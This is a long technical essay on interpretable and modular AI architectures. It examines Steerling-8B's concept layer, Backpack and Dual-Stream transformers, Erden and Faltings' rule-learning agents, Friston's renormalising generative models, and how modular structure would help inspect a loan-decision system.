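Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues describe, applies this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It comes from Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, so its reported experiments deserve more weight than its general claims. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Its concept layer comes after the last transformer layer and rewrites the final activations h as a sum:

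h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each K is the fixed direction of a supervised concept, and k is its activation. Each U is the fixed direction of a discovered concept, and u is its activation. The residual ε is whatever the concepts don't capture, so it acts as a side channel. A final matrix maps h̄ to token scores. Because this step is linear, each score is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

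There are 33,732 supervised concepts. To create them, the team had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the training text. Its labels only show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training combines the activations at the passage's tokens:

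P(concept occurs) = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

Two tokens with activations of 0.5, for example, give a probability of 0.75.

The team also showed annotators the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable idea. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, they rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. These ratings support the names as descriptions of the word lists, but they don't show whether Steerling's variables mean what their names suggest.

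Steerling learns the other 101,196 concepts during training, without labels. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, people identify each one afterwards by looking at the words it promotes most. Adebayo's *Interpretable Intelligence* (2026) reports that one of these concepts responds to British spelling and another to "you" in six languages. People therefore have to interpret three quarters of Steerling's concepts after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

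Steerling's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the directions of its 33,732 supervised concepts have to overlap. Madsen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the concept layer "sidesteps superposition by construction". The discovered concepts overlap even more, because the team built all their directions from 256 shared ones to save memory. With so much overlap, the same activations can be written as many different sums of concept directions. Labels help determine which sum the model uses for the supervised concepts, but nothing outside the model does this for the discovered ones.

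### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

Steerling computes the residual by subtracting the concepts' contributions from h. The contributions and the residual therefore add up to exactly h, and the concept layer doesn't change the transformer's output unless someone intervenes. This would be true even if the concepts were random directions with random names. The split's usefulness depends on how little is left in the residual and whether the names describe the concepts accurately.

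Several parts of the training push information out of the residual. One loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the supervised ones leave over. Late in training, the procedure also drops the residual at a rate of 30%, so that the model can't rely on it. Madsen and colleagues then measure the concepts' share of a score as

share = (|K part| + |U part|) / (|K part| + |U part| + |ε part|)

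The average share is 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after instruction training. This measure combines supervised and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through concepts that had names from the start. It also ignores the sign of each contribution. If the supervised concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, even though their contributions cancel out and the final score equals the residual's contribution.

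Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing it from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without a residual from the start is much more harmful. In a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and sent every prediction through the concepts. The final model keeps one to preserve capability, a compromise also found in earlier bottleneck models.

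Information can also leak between the two vocabularies. Another loss discourages this by penalizing correlations between the supervised and discovered parts, but it catches only linear relationships. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, so the final chat model separates the two less cleanly than the base model.

### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer to measure how much it worsens performance. They conclude that it adds a small penalty that stays the same at larger scales. This is plausible, since the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. However, the models they compared were much smaller than Steerling, whose training took about 250 times as much computation as the largest training run in the comparison. Steerling's loss was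 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models.

At full size, Steerling is compared with other groups' models, which differ in data and training. Its base model averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size score between 48.2 and 67.3. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so Steerling's result is respectable. After instruction training, it averages 33.6 on a different set of tests, against 54.7 for LLaDA, another diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. These gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer alone. For example, the team found that masking too many tokens late in the main training run damaged Steerling's general knowledge, which a later stage of training had to repair.

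### Turning concepts up and down

If the concepts work as their names suggest, strengthening one should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's direction to the activations inside the transformer, then having a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The table shows averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts.

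| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Before Madsen and colleagues added a training phase that rewarded the model for responding to such injections, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. They attribute this to the model never having been exposed to injections before. So a direction can contribute to the final scores without the earlier layers being able to use it.

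A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the last step, because removing a concept's contribution changes the score by simple arithmetic. The objection is stronger for the earlier steps, because the transformer could reach its answer through quite different variables, and the concept layer would then describe the result instead of the reasoning.

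Switching concepts off is also less tidy than in the three-concept example. When the team subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, just as "referee" did without "formal tone". Their solution is to subtract only the positive part of the concept's effect:

new score = old score − s × ReLU(effect of the concept on that word)

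where s sets the strength. They combine this with pushing the transformer's activations away from the concept. The method avoids promoting stray words, but it no longer removes exactly what the concept contributed.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the concepts behind a harmful answer and suppresses them. Adebayo reports that this reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. That is a useful effect for an edit that needs no retraining, though more than a quarter of the outputs were still harmful. Adebayo's essay doesn't include the edited model's failure rate on harmless requests, which matters because suppressing enough concepts would make any model less harmful by making it less capable.

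### Fixed word senses

Other designs separate information by where it comes from instead of by named concepts. In the Backpack language model, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, every word in the vocabulary has several fixed vectors, which tend to capture different senses of the word. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum:

scores = Unembed(Σ αᵢ(x) · vᵢ)

The vᵢ are the sense vectors of the words in the text. The weights αᵢ depend on the context x and are never negative. Unembed turns the weighted sum into scores for the next word. "Court" might have one vector that promotes "judge" and another that promotes "tennis". In a report about a trial, the first would get most of the weight.

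The model reuses the same sense vectors in every context, so editing the legal sense of "court" changes its effect wherever the word occurs, in proportion to that sense's weight there. However, the senses don't come with names, and a transformer still computes the weights. An inspector can see that the model gave the legal sense a large weight, but would have to study the transformer to find out why.

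### The Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, separate information throughout the network instead of only at the output. They split the residual stream, which attention and feedforward layers normally share, into two parts that add up to the whole:

x = x_token + x_context

Attention layers write only to the token stream, which starts with the words of the text. Feedforward layers write only to the context stream, which starts empty. Both kinds of layer can read the sum of the two streams, so the design restricts where layers write more than what they read.

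A second restriction limits how much the channels of different attention heads can mix. The strictest version keeps them separate in both the feedforward layers and the part of attention that carries content. A milder version lets heads exchange content through a single weight for each pair. With six heads, these weights form a table of 36 numbers that a person can read directly.

| Mixing between heads | Loss | Increase |
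|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One weight per pair in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or feedforward layers | 2.62 | 8% |

These results come from models with about 29 million parameters, trained on school materials for maths, science and reading. All four models in the table already had separate streams, which raised the loss by about 3% in another experiment, so the total increase in loss over an ordinary transformer is probably more than 8%. A similar rise was equivalent to undoing 88% of the training in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, although percentages from such different models are only roughly comparable.

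Kerce and Fox removed each stream from a trained model to check that the streams do different jobs. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. They take this as confirmation that the streams' functions are separate. The results show that both streams matter and the token stream matters more, but both figures measure performance on the same overall task, so they can't show a double dissociation.

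The evidence that the heads specialise is stronger. With no mixing between heads in attention, the best head for linking pronouns and descriptions to what they refer to attended most strongly to the right word in 48% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. But even the strictest version determines where to attend using dense matrices that take both streams as input, so it is easier to trace where a head's output goes than why the head attended to a particular word.

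### Names at one level

A strict concept bottleneck comes close to two parts of the modular ideal. Its variables are separate, and the interface between the two halves of the model is narrow because only a short list of these variables passes through it. Steerling also has separate variables, but its interface isn't narrow, because its concepts and residual together pass on everything in the original activations.

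Neither design has much hierarchy. Steerling's vocabulary includes broad and narrow subjects, and Madsen and colleagues arranged the names in a tree based on the Library of Congress's book classification system. They use the tree to check which subjects the vocabulary covers, but the model treats the concepts as a flat list. It doesn't build broad concepts from narrower ones or use one concept to find another. Madsen and colleagues suggest hierarchical vocabularies as future work.

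Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A concept layer at the end of the network might show that a concept for Texan cities contributed to the answer "Austin". It couldn't show whether the model had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, because any such step would have taken place in the 32 transformer layers below, which are as dense as those of any other model.

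## Learning discrete structure instead of tuning continuous weights

In networks with sparse connections, experts or concept layers, people still choose the architecture and gradient descent tunes the weights inside it. A more radical option is for the system to learn which parts exist and how they connect, by adding and removing whole parts as it observes the world. Two groups have built small systems that do this. One system forms logical rules from single observations, and the other builds a hierarchy from recurring patterns.

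### One proposed cause for three problems

Neural networks are hard to understand, lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and combine poorly with planning. Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Agential AI for Integrated Continual Learning, Deliberative Behavior, and Comprehensible Models* that these problems have a single cause. A network approximates the world by adjusting continuous weights in a fixed, overparameterised architecture, which spreads information across the weights instead of capturing the structure of the problem.

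Forgetting is the clearest problem with tuning continuous weights. If a network learns to recognise cats and then trains only on dogs, nothing in the loss protects the weights it uses to recognise cats. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), Erden and Faltings call this "destructive adaptation", because training overwrites what the network had learned. They attribute it to information being mixed together in the weights, and say this mixing also prevents a person from interpreting the weights and a planner from looking up what would bring about a goal.

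Their alternative, Agential AI, has three components. Modelleyen learns a model of the environment, Planlayan uses the model to plan, and a third mechanism divides plans into subgoals.

### How Modelleyen learns a rule

Modelleyen describes the world with state variables, each of which is active (1), inactive (−1) or unobserved (0). Some are direct observations, such as "the door is open". Each observation has two other variables that record changes. For the door, one records that it has just opened and the other that it has just closed. The model predicts these changes.

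The parts it learns are conditioning variables. Each has positive sources, negative sources and one or more targets, and stands for the rule that if all the positive sources and none of the negative sources are active, the targets will be active at the next step. When the source conditions hold, the variable is active if the targets respond and inactive if they do not. Otherwise it is 0.

Modelleyen changes these variables in three ways:

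- **Formation.** When something becomes active without an explanation, Modelleyen creates a conditioning variable and makes nearly everything that was active at the time a positive source. The variable can never gain another positive source.
- **Negative sources.** The first time the conditions hold but the target stays inactive, the variable takes whatever else was active as negative sources. This happens only once.
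- **Refinement.** Later observations remove sources that seem unnecessary.

*A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning* (2025) describes this as overfitting to each new observation and then simplifying. Erden and Faltings give the example of a world in which Y follows if X0 is active and X2 is not.

| Observation | Change | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X0 and X1, then Y | Create a variable with both as positive sources | Y if X0 and X1 |
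| X0, then Y | Remove X1 | Y if X0 |
| X0, X2 and X3, then no Y | Add X2 and X3 as negative sources | Y if X0 and neither X2 nor X3 |
| X0 and X2, then no Y | Remove X3 | Y if X0 and not X2 |

Four observations are enough to learn the rule, and a person can read it at every stage. Removing X1 is safer than removing X3, however. Y occurred without X1, so X1 can't be necessary. The last observation shows that X2 can prevent Y without X3, but X3 might also prevent Y without X2. Modelleyen uses the simpler rule and would have to correct it later if X3 can prevent Y alone.

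It makes such corrections by making one conditioning variable the target of another. Suppose the first variable's rule sometimes fails, but holds whenever X4 is also active. A second variable, with X4 as its source and the first variable as its target, can then predict when the rule will hold. A chain of variables expresses "and", while several variables with the same target express "or", so the model can in principle represent any logical function.

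### What the theorem guarantees

Erden and Faltings prove a theorem about forgetting. When a new observation changes a conditioning variable, the variable's state in response to every earlier observation stays the same, as long as the variable keeps the same targets and the change is not the one-time addition of negative sources. This holds because every other change only removes sources, and an observation that satisfied all the original requirements also satisfies those that remain.

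This reasoning works for observations that satisfied the variable's conditions, but it seems to fail for some that did not. Suppose that between the first two rows of the table, X0 and X2 occur without X1 or Y. The variable still requires X1, so its state is 0. The next observation removes that requirement. If X0 and X2 then occur again without Y, the conditions hold and the state is −1. The variable now makes a wrong prediction in a case where it previously made none. Erden (2026), in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, avoids this problem by stating the guarantee more narrowly: an observation that satisfied a unit before a refinement still satisfies it afterwards.

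The theorem also applies only to each variable separately. The model's overall prediction can still change when Modelleyen adds a suppressing connection or removes a variable, so Erden and Faltings rely on experiments to show that the whole system retains what it has learned.

### Planning backward and finding subgoals

Planlayan plans backward from the goal to the current state. Suppose the goal is to be outside, and the model contains two rules: stepping forward leads outside if the door is open, and turning the key opens the door if the agent has the key. The planner looks up what leads outside and finds that the door must be open. It then looks up what opens the door and finds that this requires the key, which the agent already has. The agent therefore turns the key, observes the result and plans again.

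Planners that use a dense model usually simulate forward from the present, because the model contains no list of causes to look up. Planlayan also needs no reward signal, so a user can give it a new goal without retraining it.

The full plan contains every route to the goal, which makes it hard to read. The third component, behaviour encapsulation, separates the routes and keeps only the connections they share. Suppose one route is to take the key from a hook, unlock the door and leave by the stairs, and another is to take the key from a drawer, unlock the door and leave by the lift. Unlocking the door is the only step in both, so it becomes a subgoal, with two ways to reach it and two ways to continue. The procedure then compares the alternatives within each half, which can produce subgoals inside subgoals.

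Separating the routes could take a great deal of computation, because twenty independent choices between two alternatives give over a million routes. Erden and Faltings acknowledge this but expect the computation to be manageable, since the procedure runs only once per plan as long as the model stays the same. So far they have demonstrated it only on finished plans, and the agent does not yet use the subgoals.

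### Results in a two-cell world

Erden and Faltings tested the system in an artificial environment with two cells, each either empty or in one of seven states. The agent had 20 possible actions, most of them useless. It first acted at random for 4,000 steps while Modelleyen learned, and took 98.1 steps on average to reach what would later be its goal. Once it had the goal and began planning, it took 7.28 steps.

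The agent did worse when the researchers added two states that switched on at random. It then took 22.33 steps on average, and the results varied widely between trials. Modelleyen has a filter for such coincidences, which measures how much a rule's conditions raise the probability of its target:

effect = [P(target | conditions) − P(target)] / P(target)

If a target occurs 20% of the time overall and 50% of the time when a rule's conditions hold, the effect is 1.5. Modelleyen discards rules whose effect is below a threshold, but some accidental rules stay above it.

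To test forgetting, the researchers had the agent learn three versions of the environment in turn, then switched learning off and returned it to the first two. The agent had kept what it learned. In the first version, it needed 10.4 steps, compared with an average of 45.6 while learning and 276 with random actions. In the second, it needed 4.3 steps, compared with 5.3 while learning.

The paper doesn't compare Modelleyen with another learning method, because Erden and Faltings know of none that does all the same things. A comparison with a simple lookup table would still have been informative. Two cells with eight possibilities each have at most 64 arrangements, so a table of what each action does in each arrangement would need at most 1,280 entries. Learning one entry would never overwrite another, and a standard planner could search the table backward. The experiment shows that Modelleyen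 works, but the environment is too small to show an advantage over memorising everything.

The method also has limits that a larger environment would expose. It needs discrete observations, and it models only what immediately follows what, so it can't learn that an event has an effect ten steps later unless something in between records the event. Planlayan ignores the precise timing of events and searches every path.

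### From named variables to handwritten digits

*Continually Learning Structured Visual Representations via Network Refinement with Rerelation* (2025), by Erden and Faltings, applies the method to images. It turns each image into a small network whose nodes are points where a shape's outline changes direction and whose edges record which point is left of or above another. A new unit starts as a copy of the network of one digit image. Refinement then removes any part missing from more than about 5% of the later examples it is compared with. This version recognised 85% of digits with three classes, but only 50% with all ten.

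Erden's 2026 system reaches 87.4% accuracy on ten classes after seeing 1,000 images once each. Its main improvement is describing a shape at several scales at once, which preserves the relations between distant points when fine detail varies. With only the finest scale, accuracy falls to 73.0%. On handwritten letters, where each of the 26 classes includes both capital and small letters, the system reaches about 62%. A unit that fully matched an image still fully matches it in about 97% of later checks.

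The mature system has about 187 units for the digits, and a person can draw each one. A person can also trace an error. In one case, the system read a 4 as a 9 because two units for 9 matched the image completely and none of the 21 units for 4 did. Erden found a deeper cause in the input. A closed 4 and a 9 can have the same turning points, and the features do not record that one has sharper corners. This explains the error much more completely than researchers can usually explain one in a dense network.

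The units are readable but can be redundant. Each has only one target, so when two classes share a shape, the system learns it separately for each class. Kumar and colleagues would call this fracture. Erden expects that letting one unit have several targets, as the original Modelleyen allowed, would fix it, but has not yet done this for images.

### Whether the three problems share a cause

Erden also compared the system with neural networks on the same 1,000 images in different orders, which tests the one-cause argument. The table shows final accuracy when the classes repeated in a fixed order and when each class appeared in a single block.

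| Method | Classes return | Classes never return |
|---|---|---|
| Erden's system | 87.4% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary network | 66.1% | 10.0% |
| Network that protects important weights | 87.9% | 10.4% |
| Network that also rehearses 80 stored images | 91.1% | 75.4% |

When classes never return, the first two networks fall to chance, while Erden's system keeps most of what it learned. But a network that stores 80 images and keeps training on them does better than Erden's system in both columns. Erden objects that this is ordinary training on a growing pool of data, not continual learning. That objection matters for a robot that can't store past data, but it doesn't support the claim that dense, opaque representations cause forgetting, because rehearsal prevents most of the forgetting and leaves the network as dense and opaque as before. Erden and Faltings themselves point out that networks don't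 forget when they learn several tasks in parallel, so the immediate cause of forgetting is that the old examples are no longer in the loss.

The other two problems, reading and planning, are also not inherent to the architecture. OpenAI trained sparse transformers with gradient descent, and some of their circuits are readable. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, used neural networks to learn a model of chess and Go, and reached superhuman play by using that model to search ahead. A weaker version of the claim still holds, that explicit, local rules make reading, remembering and planning easier at the same time. But this doesn't imply that dense weights cause all three difficulties, or that fixing one would fix the others.

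### Turning recurring patterns into states

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, build discrete structure in a different way. Their work belongs to active inference, a theory that treats perception, learning and action as a single process of probabilistic inference. An agent has a model of how hidden states cause its observations. It infers the states that best explain what it observes, and chooses actions by their expected free energy, which is roughly

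G = risk + ambiguity − information gain

Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. The probability of choosing a course of action is proportional to e^(−αG), where α sets how strongly the agent favors options with lower G. With α = 1 and two available options, one with G = 1 and the other with G = 2, the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

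Models of this kind become unmanageable when a single layer has to list every possible state of the world. Friston and colleagues therefore use a hierarchy, which they call a renormalising generative model after the coarse-graining procedure in physics. They build each higher level by grouping neighbouring variables in the level below, giving each distinct pattern in a group its own discrete state, and treating those states as the variables of the new level.

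Take three 4 × 4 images, with 1 for a black pixel and the rows separated by slashes:

- I: 1000 / 1000 / 1000 / 1000
- L: 1000 / 1000 / 1000 / 1111
- C: 1111 / 1000 / 1000 / 1111

Cutting each image into 2 × 2 blocks gives four groups of pixels. Within each group, patterns are numbered in the order they first appear.

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
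| I | 10/10 = state 1 | 00/00 = state 1 | 10/10 = state 1 | 00/00 = state 1 | state 1 |
| L | 10/10 = state 1 | 00/00 = state 1 | 10/11 = state 2 | 00/11 = state 2 | state 2 |
| C | 11/10 = state 2 | 11/00 = state 2 | 10/11 = state 2 | 00/11 = state 2 | state 3 |

Sixteen pixels become four block states, which become one state for the whole image. The hierarchy also works downward. If only the top right block is visible and it contains 11/00, the image must be C, and the model can fill in the other three blocks.

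The example also shows two weaknesses. The vertical stroke 10/10 occurs in two places in I, but each location has its own list, so the model stores the stroke twice. Friston and colleagues could have made all locations share one list, but chose not to because the centre and edges of their images vary in different ways. The second weakness is that the top level has no state for a new combination of familiar blocks, such as 1111 / 1000 / 1000 / 1000. This shape shares two blocks with I and two with C, so the model can only treat it as a poor version of one or the other. Friston and colleagues partly address this by giving every state a small probability of producing other patterns, then adjusting the probabilities by counting what occurs in more data.

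### Sequences as single events

The same step works over time. Each group passes up its current state together with a "path", a label for the rule that determines which state comes next. A higher state can therefore stand for a short sequence by specifying its starting state and its path. If each level joins two steps of the level below, the third level has one event for every four steps of the first.

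The original paper is hard to reproduce because many details exist only in its code. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the method and translates it into Python. The general version of the procedure calculates the mutual information between each pair of variables, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then groups the variables that share the most, so it does not have to group by position.

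Zaghw and colleagues, who include Friston, also found differences between the published equations and the code. For example, the equations let a group pass uncertainty about its state to the next level up, but the code that builds the hierarchy passes up a single definite state. Their translation matched the original code on three demonstrations. They make clear that this match confirms the translation, not the framework itself.

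### Digits, videos and games

To recognise handwritten digits, Friston and colleagues first compressed small patches of pixels into a few numbers and rounded each number to one of seven levels. They built the hierarchy from 13 examples of each digit, then presented 10,000 more images to adjust its probabilities, using only the images that would make the model more informative, about a fifth of them. The model recognised 95.1% of 1,000 new digits.

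The model was 99.8% accurate on the half of the test images to which it assigned the highest probability, which the paper calls state of the art on "a self-selected subset of test data". Other classifiers would also score higher if they were tested without the half of the images that were hardest for them. The fairer figure is 95.1%, whereas small convolutional networks trained on the full set of 60,000 images exceed 99%.

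The researchers also compressed short recordings. A model of a dove flapping its wings represented each cycle as eight events. Given only a quarter of the picture, it filled in the rest by the sixth frame. A model of a robin feeding continued to predict the bird's movements through short gaps in the video, and another model turned a jazz piano recording into 16 events of one bar each. In each test, the model completed or continued material it had already learned, so the results show good compression and recall more than an ability to handle new scenes.

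In the games, the model had to act. For a simplified version of Pong, the researchers generated 21,280 frames of random play and kept 1,024, choosing stretches that led from one hit to the next without a miss. The model took 18 seconds to build on a personal computer. It then worked backward from events that contained a hit, much as Planlayan does, and did not miss the ball in a test of 512 frames, even though the researchers made its movements slightly unreliable. In a simplified Breakout, it missed occasionally and could recover only after reaching a situation it recognised.

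The Pong model learned 233 events from 1,024 frames. Those frames contain only 256 stretches of four frames, so about nine out of ten stretches became a separate event. The model plays well largely because it has stored pieces of successful play and can switch between them. Friston and colleagues accept that such models are brittle and do not respond to events they have not encountered. They also decline to benchmark the models because they say the aim is to maximise the evidence for a model, not its accuracy.

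### How far this is from a language model

The table compares these systems with EMO, the mixture-of-experts language model described earlier. The systems' parts are of different kinds, so only very large differences in the table are meaningful.

| System | Learned parts | Training data | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erden's system | 187 units | 1,000 images | Recognise ten digits |
| Friston and colleagues, digits | Over 6,000 states at the lowest level | 10,000 images | Recognise ten digits |
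| Friston and colleagues, Pong | 233 events | 1,024 selected frames | Return a ball |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters | About 1 trillion tokens | Continue and answer questions about general text |

A small demonstration doesn't prove that a method can't scale, and neural networks once looked limited too. Erden's system grew more slowly than the number of classes, from about 264 units to 484 (1.8 times as many) when going from 10 to 26 classes of letters (2.6 times as many). For each image, the system searches for the best match between its units and the outline. In the ten-digit model, it checked fewer than half of its units on average, but nearly all of them in the worst case.

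Renormalising models are hard to apply to language because they need a state for each distinct pattern, and almost every passage longer than a few words is distinct. If the top levels represented text the way they represented Pong, they would need nearly as many states as there are passages. A language model handles new sentences by combining what it has learned about words, grammar and topics. Friston and colleagues raise the question of language but do not pursue it. Neither group has yet trained a system that predicts ordinary text.

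### Whether millions of discrete parts stay readable

At one minute per unit, a person could read all 187 digit units in about three hours, but a million units would take almost six years at eight hours a day. Each unit would still have a definite condition that the reader could check, which is more than most dense networks offer. But the reader would know as little about the whole as someone who has read every line of a huge, undocumented program.

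Even the small systems show signs of this problem. Erden and Faltings describe the full plan for their two-cell world as very complex, and they needed encapsulation to make it readable. In the digit system, more than half of the units are negative units, which suppress a class or another unit, so a positive unit's contribution depends on which other units are active. Digits that are easily confused accumulate many negative units. The number of interactions to check can therefore grow much faster than the number of units.

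In their paper on evolutionary biology, Erden and Faltings concede that a system trained on vast amounts of data may not be comprehensible at every level at once, but they think it reasonable to expect clarity at higher levels of abstraction. That would require the learned hierarchy to match divisions that people find meaningful, and neither method ensures this. A renormalising model forms its levels by grouping variables that are neighbours or share information, and someone has to study a state that represents "these four blocks in this arrangement" before it can be named.

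### Where the variables come from

Modelleyen's rules were readable partly because its inputs already had meanings. The rule-learning procedure would do badly with raw pixels. If a new unit began with all the dark pixels in one 7 and dropped those missing from the next, a few 7s written in slightly different positions could leave it with almost no pixels, so Erden and Faltings first convert images into turning points. They designed this conversion by hand, and it works only for clean outlines. Erden's 2026 experiments left out about 15% of the digit images, including those with broken strokes. Photographs would need features that nobody has yet designed.

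Erden and Faltings suggest that a pretrained neural network could supply the features. This might well work, but the readable rules would then depend on features from a dense network. An inspector could see that the system recognised a cat from "ear" and "whisker" without knowing why the network output "ear". Steerling has the same problem, because dense layers compute its readable concepts.

Friston and colleagues avoid hand-designed features by finding the patterns along which small image patches vary most. This method needs no labels, but it makes the lowest level sensitive to position, because moving a line by two pixels can change the state of every patch it crosses.

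Fixed blocks cause a similar problem in text, even though tokens are already discrete. Grouping "the cat sat down" in pairs gives "the cat" and "sat down". Adding "yesterday" at the start gives "yesterday the", "cat sat" and a leftover "down", so the two sentences share no pairs. Grouping by mutual information could help find better boundaries. Another problem is that distinct states have no built-in similarity. "Doctor" and "physician" would begin as unrelated symbols, and the model would have to learn from many examples that the same things follow from both. Dense networks use continuous numbers, which make them hard to read but let them represent such words by nearby directions, so what they learn about one carries over to the other.

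## How modular structure changes inspection, and the case against relying on it

Readable parts help an inspector only if they make it easier to answer a question about the whole system. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and an inspector has to find out whether an applicant's ethnicity affects the decision. With a dense network, the inspector can try thousands of applications and look for a pattern, but can't be sure that those include the cases that matter. If the system instead has 20 parts in four groups, which read the application, estimate income, assess risk, and make the decision, the inspector can do five more things. Each depends on an assumption that may be false.

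### Five checks and what they depend on

The inspector can begin by testing one part against its stated job. A part that converts weekly wages to annual income should turn £500 into £26,000. Passing such tests means little unless the description also holds for inputs nobody thought to try. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this point about recent claims that most neurons are readable, arguing that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations and should at least tell people more than reading the prompt would. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts written to defeat safeguards. The bank's inspector would similarly need to test with forged payslips as well as ordinary ones.

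Next, the inspector can check the interfaces, for example that the income group passes on only the one figure it is supposed to. But that figure can carry information about things other than income, as leaky concept variables do. Incomes of £26,000.01 and £26,000.02 might represent the same salary but different ethnicities. Rounding to the nearest thousand pounds would remove this particular code, so engineers can sometimes enforce a narrow interface instead of hoping that training produces one.

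The third step is to combine the findings and work out what the whole system will do, and small errors can add up. If each of the 20 parts departs from its description on 1% of applications, independently of the others, at least one part will do so on about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18). Many of these errors will be harmless, but an error in one part can also give the next part an input unlike any in its tests. Some of the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues tested failed in this way.

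If the bank later changes how the system converts wages, the inspector can reasonably recheck only the new converter and the parts that use its output, provided the engineers froze everything else. Ordinary retraining changes nearly every weight, so the earlier findings may no longer apply to any part. Even with the other parts frozen, testing the new converter alone isn't enough, because it may work less well once it is back in the system, as EMO's retrained experts did.

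Finally, the inspector can remove a part. If one part guesses nationality from names, and removing it changes who gets a loan, then the decisions depended on it. If nothing changes, the part may have been unused, or another part may do the same job. Removing the part can also damage a legitimate function, such as a fraud check that uses it.

### How many interactions there are to check

Most of the saving comes from having fewer interactions to check. If any of the 20 parts can affect any other, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to check. If the parts are split into four groups of five and interact freely only within their own group, each group has 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, or 40 in all. If each group interacts with the others only as a unit, there are another 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs of groups. That makes 46 checks, about a quarter as many.

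The saving grows with the size of the system. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs. If the parts are arranged in groups of ten, and those groups in larger groups of ten, as in Hora's watches, only 4,995 pairs need checking, or 1% as many.

Suppose a part in the reading group passes the applicant's postcode to a part in the decision group through an undeclared connection. An inspector who knows about the connection can treat the two groups as a single group of ten. The total rises to 45 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 68, which is still manageable. An inspector who only suspects a connection somewhere has to check all 150 pairs of parts in different groups, as well as the 40 pairs within groups. This brings the total back to 190, even though 149 of the 150 extra checks will find nothing.

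This reduction in inspection work therefore requires a guarantee that the other connections don't exist. A sparse network can provide one for direct connections, because a weight of zero carries no signal and a computer can check millions of weights in seconds. A transformer can't provide this guarantee, because its layers share the residual stream, which gives each part a possible route to every later one. The inspector has to study the model's behaviour as well as its wiring to find out which of these routes it uses. The designs of Mankash and colleagues and of Kerce and Fox close only some of them.

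### Whether a readable system could be as capable

Some critics of deep learning describe its models as "giant inscrutable matrices" and would prefer to build AI from something else. Others reply that a more readable system of equal power is probably not possible. They point out that all intelligent animals, including those whose intelligence evolved separately, have brains made of huge numbers of similar, connected units. Programmers spent decades writing specialised systems for vision, speech and translation, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years. Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical rules, never came close to matching neural networks.

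They add that artificial networks are the easiest to study of the networks known to produce intelligence. A researcher can read every weight, change any of them, and run the same input again. Brain cells fire at their own times, and even one connection's strength is hard to measure.

Their most important argument is that a capable language model would be hard to understand whatever it was made of, because it has to store an enormous number of facts and exceptions, such as that tyres are usually black except when they are muddy. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and a diagram with 175 billion arrows between numbered boxes would be no easier to read than the weights. Similarly, Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

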